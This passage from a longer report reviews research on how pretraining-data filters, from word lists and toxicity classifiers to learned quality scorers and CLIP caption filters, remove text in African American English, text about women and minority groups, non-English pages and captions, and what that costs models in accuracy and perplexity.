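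Other filters in the audit have stayed in use longer. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes using CCNet's perplexity scores to drop documents that scored below 10 or above 1,000. FineWeb still applies the MassiveText rules, and *GneissWeb* reports that its language detector is fastText, one of the four in the audit. The MassiveText rules removed 47% of pages about women's fashion and 19% of pages about law, mostly because the pages were too short or too repetitive.

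In the audit, the bottom tenth of pages for fastText scored below 0.68, close to FineWeb's own cut-off of 0.65. At the audit's cut-off, fastText removed about a fifth of the pages from fashion sites and online shops, and 18% of those by production designers. The audit only included pages with English scores above 0.5, so these figures leave out the lowest-scoring pages.

The newer quality scorers need their own tests. In the closest one, Wettig and colleagues ran their QuRating scorer, which imitates GPT-3.5's judgments, on the *AboutMe* pages. Besides the large differences between occupations described earlier, they found that selecting for facts or required expertise tended to remove pages by people in conventionally female roles, such as manicurists and those who call themselves "mommy". Selecting for writing style tended to remove pages by YouTubers and hackers. Regional differences were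 smaller. When they used their weighted random draw to keep 10% of all pages based on educational value, they kept 8% of pages from Eastern Asia and 10% of those from Northern Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa.

Wettig and colleagues describe these results as slightly more balanced than those of the older filters. But the audit of the older filters kept only the top-scoring pages, so much of the difference may come from the random draw.

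FineWeb-Edu's classifier probably scores researchers' pages higher than florists', since it favors science and reference pages. The *AboutMe* data and the newer classifiers are public, so running the same test on those classifiers would be fairly easy. Some developers have begun to examine such effects. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), for instance, includes an analysis of regional and cultural bias.

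A test based on self-descriptions would still miss some groups. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because few people state them in their self-descriptions, and guessing would introduce errors. Job titles and postcodes also cannot show how a filter treats a language variety such as African American English.

### Does a low score mean a loss?

If a filter removes more of one group's text than another's, the group's share of the corpus shrinks, but the removed text may not have been useful. Many home inspectors' websites are probably short advertisements that resemble thousands of others. In samples from the heavily filtered topics, Lucy and colleagues found pages that listed product names and specifications and had probably relied on pictures. A language model trained on text alone would learn little from some of these pages, even if the original site was excellent.

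A filter that made no mistakes could still keep very different shares of different groups' pages. If half of historians' pages and a tenth of home inspectors' pages were useful, it would keep 50% of the historians' pages and 10% of the home inspectors'. A filter that kept 10% of each group's pages could still discard every useful page by a home inspector, if none of the home inspectors' pages it kept were useful.

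Neither audit measured how useful the rejected pages were. The closest evidence comes from the TOEFL essays, which examiners had graded independently of the filter. These essays suggest that the filter rejects a lot of competent writing because of its subject, though a good exam essay isn't necessarily good training data.

Usefulness also depends on what the model is for. A quilter's blog could help a model answer questions about quilting, even though it won't help with school science. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because any choice of text rests on assumptions about whose language is worth learning from. Developers can still use filters, but those assumptions are a good reason to state what a filter is meant to select. Some authors may also be glad to be left out, because Lucy and colleagues point out that people may not want companies to train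 models on their work without permission.

A newer study did ask people to judge text that filters had flagged, though the filters targeted harmful content rather than low quality. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and decide whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters had flagged. One student wanted to keep a flagged sentence about how to examine a wart because people with the condition might need the information.

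The true share of mistaken removals could be quite different, because two students are too few to settle what counts as harmful and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The students also judged harm rather than usefulness, so some of the sentences they considered harmless may still have no value as training data.

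## What happens to dialects and to text about minority groups?

Filters can remove text written in a particular dialect and text about a particular group, such as African Americans, whoever wrote it. A filter may do one without the other. The best-studied dialect is African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many African Americans use. For example, the "be" in "He be driving" shows that he drives regularly, and speakers can leave out the "is" in "he is at home".

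### How much African American English do the corpora contain?

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 public corpora for African American English. They used an older classifier trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and census figures on race and ethnicity. It gives each document a probability for African American, Hispanic-aligned, white-aligned and other English, and the team counted a document as African American English if that was the most probable of the four. For the largest corpora, they searched a 250-gigabyte sample.

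| Corpus | Share of documents classed as African American English |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

The most useful comparison is between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because a learned filter produced the second from the first. Documents classed as African American English make up 0.03% of FineWeb and about a thirtieth of that share in FineWeb-Edu, or 15,907 of 1.8 billion documents. The filter therefore kept them about a thirtieth as often as the average document.

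Subject matter probably explains some of the drop, since FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores science and history higher than music and celebrities. But in the earlier comparison of topics, entertainment's share fell only to about a fifth. Informal style may explain some of the rest.

African American English was scarce before any learned filter ran, though. Even RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered, has fewer than one document in 500 in the dialect. People who speak it may write closer to mainstream English on their websites, and much of the English-language web comes from outside the United States.

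### What the dialect classifier picks up

These shares are only as accurate as the classifier, which makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics, to judge a total of 1,054 documents from C4 that the classifier had flagged. The annotators found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more.

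Oddly, the classifier was wrong more often when it was more confident. Many of the documents it misclassified were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. A word-based classifier may rate a page containing only rappers' names as more typical of the dialect than a page of ordinary sentences. The classifier also flagged texts in other varieties, including one in Hawaiian Creole.

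The true shares could be lower or higher than the table suggests, because the classifier must also miss some real African American English, and the annotators read only flagged documents with a probability of at least 0.5. Most of the flagged documents in C4 fall below that threshold.

The comparison between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu would still hold if the dialect classifier made the same mistakes in both datasets, but it may not have. A filter for educational value should be good at removing lists of search terms, so part of the thirtyfold drop could be the removal of spam that the classifier had mislabelled as dialect.

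### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters on two equal-sized groups of documents from RedPajama-v2. The classifier had rated the documents in one group at least 80% likely to be African American English, and those in the other at least 80% likely to be mainstream white English. They put the filters' scores on a common scale, where a higher score means that a filter is more likely to keep the text. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language detector and the toxicity classifier, gave the African American English group a lower average score.

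This is some of the best evidence available on learned filters and dialect, but there are reasons for caution. The 16 filters aren't all independent, since four are the separate criteria of QuRating and five come from Li and colleagues' experiments for DCLM. The African American English documents were also shorter, averaging about 510 in length compared with 785, and some filters favour long documents.

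A more serious problem is that the test used only documents to which the classifier gave a high probability of being African American English. In C4, annotators confirmed the dialect least often in such documents, in less than a third of cases. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the test documents labeled African American English were not in that dialect, and the filters may have been giving low scores to keyword lists.

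A group of pages can also have a lower average score and still lose fewer pages to a filter. Suppose 100 mainstream pages all score 0.5, while 80 of 100 dialect pages score 0.3 and the other 20 score 0.9. The dialect pages have a lower average, 0.42, but a filter with a cut-off of 0.8 would keep 20 of them and none of the mainstream pages. Real scores are unlikely to be this lopsided, but a strict filter keeps only the highest-scoring pages, and averages don't show how many of those each group has.

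Two of the three exceptions were filters with Wikipedia in their trusted sets. This is surprising because *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) states that filtering by Wikipedia's standard will mainly preserve Standard American English. The reason may again be subject matter, since Wikipedia has a great deal about musicians and so did many of the flagged pages. The result is also compatible with the paper's claim, because if nearly all of a pool is in mainstream English, nearly all of the filtered corpus will be too, even if the filter slightly prefers the few dialect pages.

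In a second test, Deas and colleagues collected African American English from known sources instead of the web. They used transcripts of conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. But transcripts of natural speech are rare on the web compared with the other two, so a crawl contains few for the filters to keep. The team suggests that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

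### When the surviving text is a caricature

If filters remove a dialect, keeping more of it may help, depending on what the text is like. Of the C4 documents that the annotators agreed had features of African American English, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker.

They thought most of those looked machine-made. Others came from companies' social media accounts, including one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Some forum posts exaggerated the dialect. A model that learned African American English from such text would learn other people's imitation of it.

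Lyrics are different because native speakers often write them. About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with known hip hop lyrics, and the true figure is probably higher because the search missed lines with altered spelling. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but they are performances, and someone asking a chatbot about a lease or a rash is unlikely to write that way.

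The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the dialect texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a language model to produce. Neither figure is very reliable. On stereotypes, the annotators agreed with each other no more than they would have by chance, though only about 14 texts were available for comparison. Deas and colleagues deliberately left the terms undefined to capture the annotators' personal views.

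Loosening a filter would therefore bring back some authentic writing along with parodies, advertisements and lists of rappers. The model's purpose also matters, because it may need to understand the dialect without ever writing it. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. For understanding the dialect, natural conversation would probably be better training data than corporate slang.

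### Word lists

Some of the best-known losses come from a word list, a much cruder tool than a trained model. C4, a corpus built from a 2019 crawl, excluded every document containing any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. Because the list is a hand-written rule, its failures aren't evidence about learned filters, but they first drew attention to the problem and are sometimes confused with the effects of trained models.

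Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist filter. The blocklist was originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In C4, it removed 42% of documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English.

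Deas and colleagues' counts for the same two versions of C4 imply a similar loss of African American English documents, 37%. This shows that the result holds up when another team runs the analysis, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both teams used the same dialect classifier. Deas and colleagues also found that all 17 grammatical constructions they looked for, such as the missing "is", became less frequent after the list had run. The order of the most common constructions changed too, so the list altered the kind of dialect that remained as well as the amount.

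Part of the gap comes directly from the words on the list. It includes a slur in the spelling that many Black speakers use among themselves. Dodge and colleagues point out that the word is less offensive in that setting, but the list applies regardless of who is speaking.

The list also can't take length into account. It removed about 8% of documents but 21% of the tokens, so the average rejected document was more than three times as long as the average document it kept. A long document is more likely to contain a listed word, which may appear only once, in a medical or legal discussion.

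Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 documents that the list had rejected into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Of all the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal. The list evidently caught a lot of pornography, but in a small sample of rejected documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" weren't offensive or sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

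### Learned toxicity scorers

A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, so unlike a word list, it can in principle use context. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested both kinds of harm filter on web pages from August 2024, along with two quality classifiers modelled on GPT-3's. They found people's names in the text and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. In their paper, "post-colonial" means people from formerly colonised countries and minorities with such origins in the West. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

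| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Word lists* | | | | |
| C4's list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase (slurs) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| *Toxicity classifiers* | | | | |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
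| *Quality classifiers* | | | | |
| Trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Trained on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Both kinds of harm filter tended to remove mentions of women at a higher rate. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically make women's underrepresentation worse, but the effect on the corpus is tiny. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and, by our calculation from the table, 21.2% after C4's list and 21.4% after Dolma's classifier. The quality classifier trained on OpenWebText wasn't designed with gender in mind, but it would raise women's share to 24.7%, a far larger change than the harm filters make.

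The harm filters' losses are also concentrated. Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was pornographic actor, although it wasn't one of the five most common in the unfiltered text. Many developers would consider this removal a success. It could weaken a model's association between women and pornography, but no models were trained in the study to test this.

The figures probably understate the damage that word lists do in practice. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the harm filters to single sentences, whereas C4's list deletes the whole document. They also counted only people with Wikidata entries, so a page about an ordinary person wouldn't be counted.

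Toxicity classifiers aren't interchangeable. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A high quality score also doesn't mean that a text is harmless. The Wikipedia-trained quality classifier kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged.

The audit by Stranisci and colleagues suggests that word lists and learned scorers can behave quite differently on text about minority groups. The researchers looked at sentences that at least one of four harm filters had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender, while Dolma's classifier had flagged 21% and 23%. The list had also flagged 61% of the sentences about women and 47% of those about men, while Dolma's classifier had flagged the two at nearly the same rate.

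Dolma's classifier had its own weak spot. It flagged 51% of sentences about people questioning their gender, compared with 24% for men.

These percentages are each filter's share of the flagged sentences, not the share of all sentences it removes. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another, and the word list accounts for 8 of the first and 50 of the second. The word list's share is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, yet it removes about six times as many sentences about the second. Finding out which group loses more would also require counting the unflagged sentences.

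In Deas and colleagues' test, the same Dolma classifier gave lower average scores to documents classed as African American English. A classifier can therefore score mentions of a group fairly evenly and still give a dialect lower scores. A developer who tests only with sentences such as "I am a transgender woman" would not detect this difference.

### Dialect gaps in recent models

Recent models handle African American English less well than Standard American English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested models on about 1,200 problems in logic, mathematics, planning and programming, each written in both dialects. Every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed worse on the African American English versions. In a further test on nine smaller open-weight models, changing the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while adding typing errors, changing the capitalisation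 or translating the problem into another language lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points.

Yang also examined how models would learn from the two versions. During training, a text's gradient specifies how each of the model's parameters should change to predict that text better, so two texts with similar gradients change the model in similar ways. Yang computed gradients for matched problems in nine base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

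| Texts compared | Average similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| Two different problems, both in Standard American English | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in both dialects | 0.35 |

Changing the dialect altered the gradient more than changing the problem did, and about as much as deleting every seventh character. Yang takes this to mean that models find the dialect harder to learn from, but a different gradient isn't necessarily a worse one. The model may have more left to learn about the dialect's spelling and grammar, in which case training on more of it could be especially useful. The different problems also came from the same benchmark and shared its format, which probably made their gradients more alike than those of two random web pages.

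The dialect was also harder for the models to predict. Their average loss per token was about 0.56 higher on the African American English versions, or a perplexity about 1.75 times as high. If the small models in perplexity filters behave similarly, such a filter would tend to rank an African American English text below its mainstream version, even though both contain the same information.

The difference can be larger in casual writing. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used ten open-weight models to compare 260 tweets in African American English with versions in standard English. Perplexity was 3.43 times as high on the tweets. When asked to assess the writers as tenants, neighbours or roommates, the models also gave negative adjectives such as "shady" about 17% more probability on average for the tweets, a small effect compared with the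 variation between individual cases.

Abdullah and Orji report that the varieties with the highest perplexity also drew the most negative associations, which they attribute to gaps in the training data. They compared only four varieties, so the pattern could easily have another cause. Nigerian Standard English had lower perplexity than standard American English and drew fewer negative words, but a language model had written the Nigerian versions, which may be why they were so predictable to other models.

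Yang's results suggest that these gaps have causes at several stages, so the scarcity of the dialect in filtered corpora may not fully explain them. Tokenizers split African American English into slightly more pieces per word, but that can't be the whole explanation, because forcing the models to read one character at a time didn't consistently narrow the accuracy gap. The scores that reward models give to answers during later training also varied with dialect. They tended to be higher for standard English in programming problems and for African American English in planning problems.

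Yang trained no models, so the study can't establish when the gap arises or isolate the effect of filtering. A model trained on unfiltered web text might show much the same gap, because the dialect is rare there too. To separate the effect of filtering from that of rarity, researchers would have to train matching models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same pool of text, then test both on the same problems in each dialect.

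## Do the same losses appear in other languages and in image data?

Most of the evidence so far comes from English text. Developers also filter French, Chinese and Arabic pages, often with models trained on fewer trusted examples, and they use related scores to choose captioned pictures for image models.

### Scoring French pages with English examples

A curator who wants a quality filter for Danish may struggle to find 100,000 good Danish texts to train it on. A multilingual embedding model can help because it is trained to turn an English page and its Danish translation into similar lists of numbers. A classifier trained only on the lists for English pages can then score Danish pages.

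Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, used the English examples behind DCLM's classifier to build a filter for other languages. They ran the examples through an embedding model that covers more than 50 languages and trained a logistic regression on the resulting embeddings. They used it to score French, German and Chinese web pages from FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb, and kept the top 10%. Training on the filtered pages raised the average score of 1.3-billion-parameter models on six tests of science and common sense by 2.6 points in French, 2.7 in German and 1.8 in Chinese.

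The choice of English examples affected the results. When Seto and colleagues trained the classifier on FineWeb-Edu's ratings instead, the French pages it selected were no better for training than unfiltered ones. They had counted any page rated 2 or higher as good, and that threshold may have been too low.

In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a separate classifier for each language "to avoid leaking language-specific biases" from one to another. They trained each one on up to 80,000 trusted texts in its language, including instructions with answers, chats and exam questions, and an equal number of random FineWeb2 pages. They kept the top 10% of pages in Chinese, German and French. The pools for Arabic and Danish were much smaller, so they kept 56% of the Arabic pages and 65% of the Danish ones.

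Averaged over many tests in these five languages, models trained on the filtered text ranked well ahead of models trained on unfiltered text. Results on single tests were less consistent, and a change of a few points on one test evidently means little. With filtering, accuracy on CMMLU, a set of exam questions written in Chinese, rose from 30.1% to 33.1%, while accuracy on a French test of factual questions fell from 7.1% to 4.4%. But when Messmer and colleagues removed the 0.14% of filtered French documents that overlapped with test questions and trained again, accuracy on the French test was 8.0%.

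In a newer study from the same group, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested whether each language needs its own classifier. They trained one classifier on trusted texts pooled from many languages, then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens of selected text. The table shows average accuracy when each filter kept 10% of pages.

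| Language | No learned filter | Classifier for that language | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% |

Both filters helped in all three languages, but the differences between the filters were small. Training the classifier on a different random sample of texts was enough to shift the French average by 0.8 points.

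A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as the French classifier did, with a correlation of 0.88. The pages it chose gave a French average of 41.5%, which is 0.6 points above the French classifier's result. That difference is within the random variation, so the two probably did about equally well.

A classifier trained on Romance languages other than French agreed less with the French one (correlation 0.71). Turki and colleagues suggest that it learned details of Spanish or Italian grammar that don't apply to French. But the classifier also used a different collection of trusted texts, which could explain the gap just as well.

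It isn't clear what a Nordic classifier detects in a French page. It may be something like density of information or, as Turki and colleagues acknowledge, formatting, because Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer templates look similar in every language. If it is formatting, a cross-lingual filter would favour encyclopedic style in dozens of other languages, as the English filters do in English.

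### Arabic filters that missed the good pages

A classifier trained on texts in the right language may still fail. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) trained three fastText classifiers for Arabic, then had people label 100 web pages as good or bad. Half of the pages were in WET, Common Crawl's plain-text format, which often mixes menus and advertisements with the article. The other half came from a program that tries to keep only the main text.

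Two of the classifiers were 94% and 92% accurate on the WET pages but found none of the good ones. The published scores imply that only 3 of the 50 pages were good, so rejecting every page would also have been 94% accurate. The third classifier found all three good pages but also accepted 22 bad ones.

Three pages are too few to prove much, but the same two classifiers also did badly on the 23 good pages in the cleanly extracted half. The last column below combines both halves.

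| Classifier | Examples of good text | Examples of bad text | Good pages found, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wikipedia | WET pages without near-copies | 2 |
| B | Wikipedia and two other curated collections | unfiltered WET pages | 9 |
| C | Wikipedia and FineWeb2 | unfiltered pages from another extractor | 25 |

All the bad examples for A and B were in WET format, so both classifiers could have learned to treat leftover menus as a sign of a bad page, even when the article was good. That doesn't explain why A also rejected 21 of the 23 good pages in the clean half. All of A's good examples came from Wikipedia, so it may have rejected pages that didn't read like an encyclopedia. C's good examples included ordinary web pages from FineWeb2, which probably helped.

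AlOtaibi and colleagues found the problem by checking the classifiers against human labels, and then used C. They also built an Arabic version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Models trained on the pages these two classifiers selected averaged 34.3% and 34.7%, compared with 34.0% without a learned filter. Repeated runs typically differed by about a third of a point, so the benefit is small at best.

For the FineWeb-Edu version, a large model rated pages for educational value. It gave the same pages lower ratings when its instructions were in Arabic than when they were in English, although the criteria were the same. The team used the English instructions because the model followed them better. With the Arabic instructions, the same cut-off would have rejected more pages.

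### Local knowledge or translated exams?

A filter for French text could improve a model's answers to translated science questions while removing pages about French law or local history. Many of the tests in these studies are translated from English, so they couldn't detect such a loss. Seto and colleagues warn that translated tests carry cultural biases and may favour models trained on English or translated text.

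They also tested regional knowledge with exam questions originally written in French. The table compares bilingual models trained on the same English text but different French text.

| French training text | Six translated tests | Regional knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| RedPajama-v2, top 10% | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| FineWeb2 | 53.7% | 31.5% |
| FineWeb2, top 10% | 55.5% | 32.8% |
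| FineWeb-Edu, translated from English | 54.2% | 29.6% |

The filter chose French pages that resembled good English ones, yet scores for regional knowledge rose slightly. The regional test is small, so the gain of about a point could be chance, and a larger model with 2.7 billion parameters showed no change. Neither result suggests that the filter removed regional knowledge. Replacing native French pages with translated English ones looks riskier, since the model trained on the translations did well on the translated tests but worst on the regional one.

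Turki and colleagues tested with INCLUDE, a set of exam questions from many countries that covers both regional and general knowledge. Their French model scored 38.7% without a learned filter and 42.2% when the pooled classifier kept the top 10% of pages. When it kept the top 15%, the score rose to 47.3%. This could mean that the stricter cut removed pages with regional facts, though this is only one comparison.

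However, INCLUDE isn't an independent test of these filters. Its questions were also in their trusted sets, so the filters were partly built to find text like the test. Messmer and colleagues also used INCLUDE as trusted text, and they note that its German questions come mostly from driving-licence exams. Both their trusted sets and their tests included translated versions of MMLU. Their French results changed little on average when they removed web pages that overlapped with test questions, so leaked answers probably don't explain the gains, but the filters' preference for exam-like subjects might.

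The tests give one score for French and one for Arabic, so they can't show whether a filter removes more text in regional varieties such as Quebec French or Moroccan Arabic. English filters tend to give dialects lower scores, and the same could easily happen in other languages. An embedding model that was trained on little text in a regional variety may not capture what a page in that variety means.

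### Scoring pictures by their captions

Developers train image models on pictures paired with text, usually the alt-text from web pages, which screen readers read aloud to blind users. Many websites fill it with search terms or words such as "blank", so developers need a way to find the captions that describe the pictures.

The usual tool has been CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers, x, and a caption into another, y. Its training pushed the lists for matching pairs to point in similar directions and those for mismatched pairs to point in different ones. The CLIP score measures how closely the directions agree:

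`score = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)`

The highest possible CLIP score is 1, but real image-text pairs score far below that. For DataComp, a benchmark that preceded DCLM, the cut-off for the top 30% of pairs was 0.243 with one version of CLIP and 0.281 with another.

A CLIP filter will give a low score to a photograph of a dog captioned "IMG_2041", as it should. It will probably also give a low score to a photograph of a dog with an accurate Tamil caption, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions.

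Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this filter in *Who's in and who's out?*, using 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool. About 36% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those passed. Because the filter keeps 30% of all pairs, these figures imply that about 20% of non-English captions passed and that English rose to roughly 57% of the filtered data. Western European languages such as Spanish and Dutch had the next-highest pass rates.

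Pictures from non-Western countries also passed filtering less often. The gap was smaller, and sometimes disappeared, among pictures with English captions, so much of it seems to come from the captions' language rather than what the pictures show.

Hong and colleagues used face-recognition software to guess the gender and age of about 11,000 people who appeared alone in pictures. Apparent men outnumbered apparent women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. The effect varied with age, as girls passed the filter more often than boys, but older women passed less often than older men.

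Pass rates also differed by race. The team grouped faces by comparing them with a database of people who had stated their own race. White faces made up two thirds of the pictures, but they passed less often than Black or Latino faces, and Asian faces passed least often. These gaps don't show that CLIP responds to the faces themselves, because software makes mistakes about both race and gender, and some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse captions.

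Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than captions with other identity words. C4's word list had a similar effect on text, although CLIP, unlike the list, isn't designed to detect offensive content. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the pool still contained a lot of pornography, and pornographic sites may use such words as search terms whether or not they fit the picture.

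### What English-only captions cost

Researchers have to train models on different selections of data to find out whether such losses affect what a model can recognise. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did this for a filter that selects by language rather than quality. They trained CLIP-style models on 10 billion image-text pairs each, using English captions only, captions in all languages, or captions in all languages machine-translated into English.

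| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Naming household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Guessing a photo's country, after 25 examples of each | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet, a standard and mostly Western test | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only model labeled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. It also correctly identified only 29.9% of objects from the lowest-income households, compared with 62.4% from the highest-income households. Training on translated captions from all languages narrowed that gap from 32.5 percentage points to 27.4, so the English filter is only part of the cause.

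A developer who looked only at ImageNet would conclude that the English filter improves the model. Even a multilingual test may not correct this impression. On one test with captions in 36 languages, the three kinds of model matched pictures with English captions about equally well. Pouget and colleagues found that tourists had probably taken most of the test's pictures of non-Western countries, so the test covered little local life despite its many languages.

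Better coverage doesn't necessarily mean a lower ImageNet score. One model trained mostly on translated captions from all languages, then on English captions at the end. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, level with the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, about two points higher.

Pouget and colleagues also repeated the comparison after removing about 60% of the pairs with a picture-caption scorer trained on data from many languages. The worldwide data still gave better results than the English-only data on landmarks and household objects. Because both sets had gone through the scorer, the comparison doesn't show what the scorer removed. These two audits date from 2024, and newer scorers trained on captions in many languages may well treat non-English captions better than CLIP did.

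## Do models trained on filtered text lose abilities?

Training only on English captions raised image models' scores on ImageNet but made them worse at identifying landmarks from around the world. Text filters can involve similar trade-offs, although researchers have documented the gains much more thoroughly than the losses.

### What improves

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from experiments in which two models differ only in their training text. In 2024, Penedo and colleagues trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters each, one on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb and the other on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy on MMLU was 33% with FineWeb and 37% with FineWeb-Edu. On ARC, a test of school science, accuracy was 46% with FineWeb and 57% with FineWeb-Edu. The filtered text also helped considerably on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science and its everyday consequences.

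Scores on tests of everyday reasoning improved less. The FineWeb-Edu team chose a minimum rating of 3 because it gave the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other tests, such as HellaSwag. In the WebOrganizer experiments of 2025, models trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored slightly worse on HellaSwag than models trained on random pages.

Li and colleagues, also in 2024, changed the filter's trusted set while keeping the model and the number of tokens fixed. Each row below shows a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. The scores are averages, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

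| Trusted set (top 10% of pages kept) | 22 main tests | All 53 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (RefinedWeb, filtered only by rules) | 36.9 | 19.8 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 34.7 | 18.7 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Instructions and explanations, as for DCLM | 41.0 | 21.4 |

DCLM's filter gained about four points on the main tests and raised MMLU accuracy from 25.4% to 29.2% (guessing gives 25%). But the filters that looked for Wikipedia or for pages linked from Reddit did worse than no learned filter. The baseline without a learned filter was RefinedWeb, which isn't exactly the pool that the filters selected from, so the smaller differences may mean little. Even so, these results support particular filters more than filtering in general.

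Averages like these can hide a drop on an individual test, and they depend on which tests are included. Keeping the top 15% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the average on the 22 main tests from 41.0 to 39.8, but made no real difference to the average across all 53 tests (21.5 against 21.4). The evidence for the stricter cut therefore comes from the main tests, which the team chose because they give stable results even with small models.

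In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and the Pile, with and without filtering by an older quality classifier that Google had used for its PaLM model. The classifier's trusted set was Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Before scoring each model on a test, they trained it further on examples from that test. The tests included 30 sets of questions from many fields, including academic and everyday ones.

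Removing the documents that the classifier rated low quality mostly improved the results, even though it left the models with less text to learn from. Every model was also trained on the same practice examples, so greater familiarity with the question format can't by itself explain the improvement. This is good evidence that the benefit was real, but the extra training might also have repaired some of the damage that filtering did.

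The benefits were uneven, and Longpre and colleagues couldn't predict them from the characteristics of the text. A filter that favours polished writing didn't always help most on questions about polished writing. In a related experiment, they removed whole sources from the Pile, such as its books or research papers. The models trained on every source performed best. The researchers recommend including even material that seems to have little to do with the model's purpose.

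### Which text becomes harder to predict

A model's accuracy on school science questions is weak evidence of how well it handles a Reddit thread. Penedo and colleagues also measured their two models' perplexity on text from many sources. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

| Text | Perplexity, trained on FineWeb | Perplexity, trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
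| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Computer code | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets classed as white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets classed as African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

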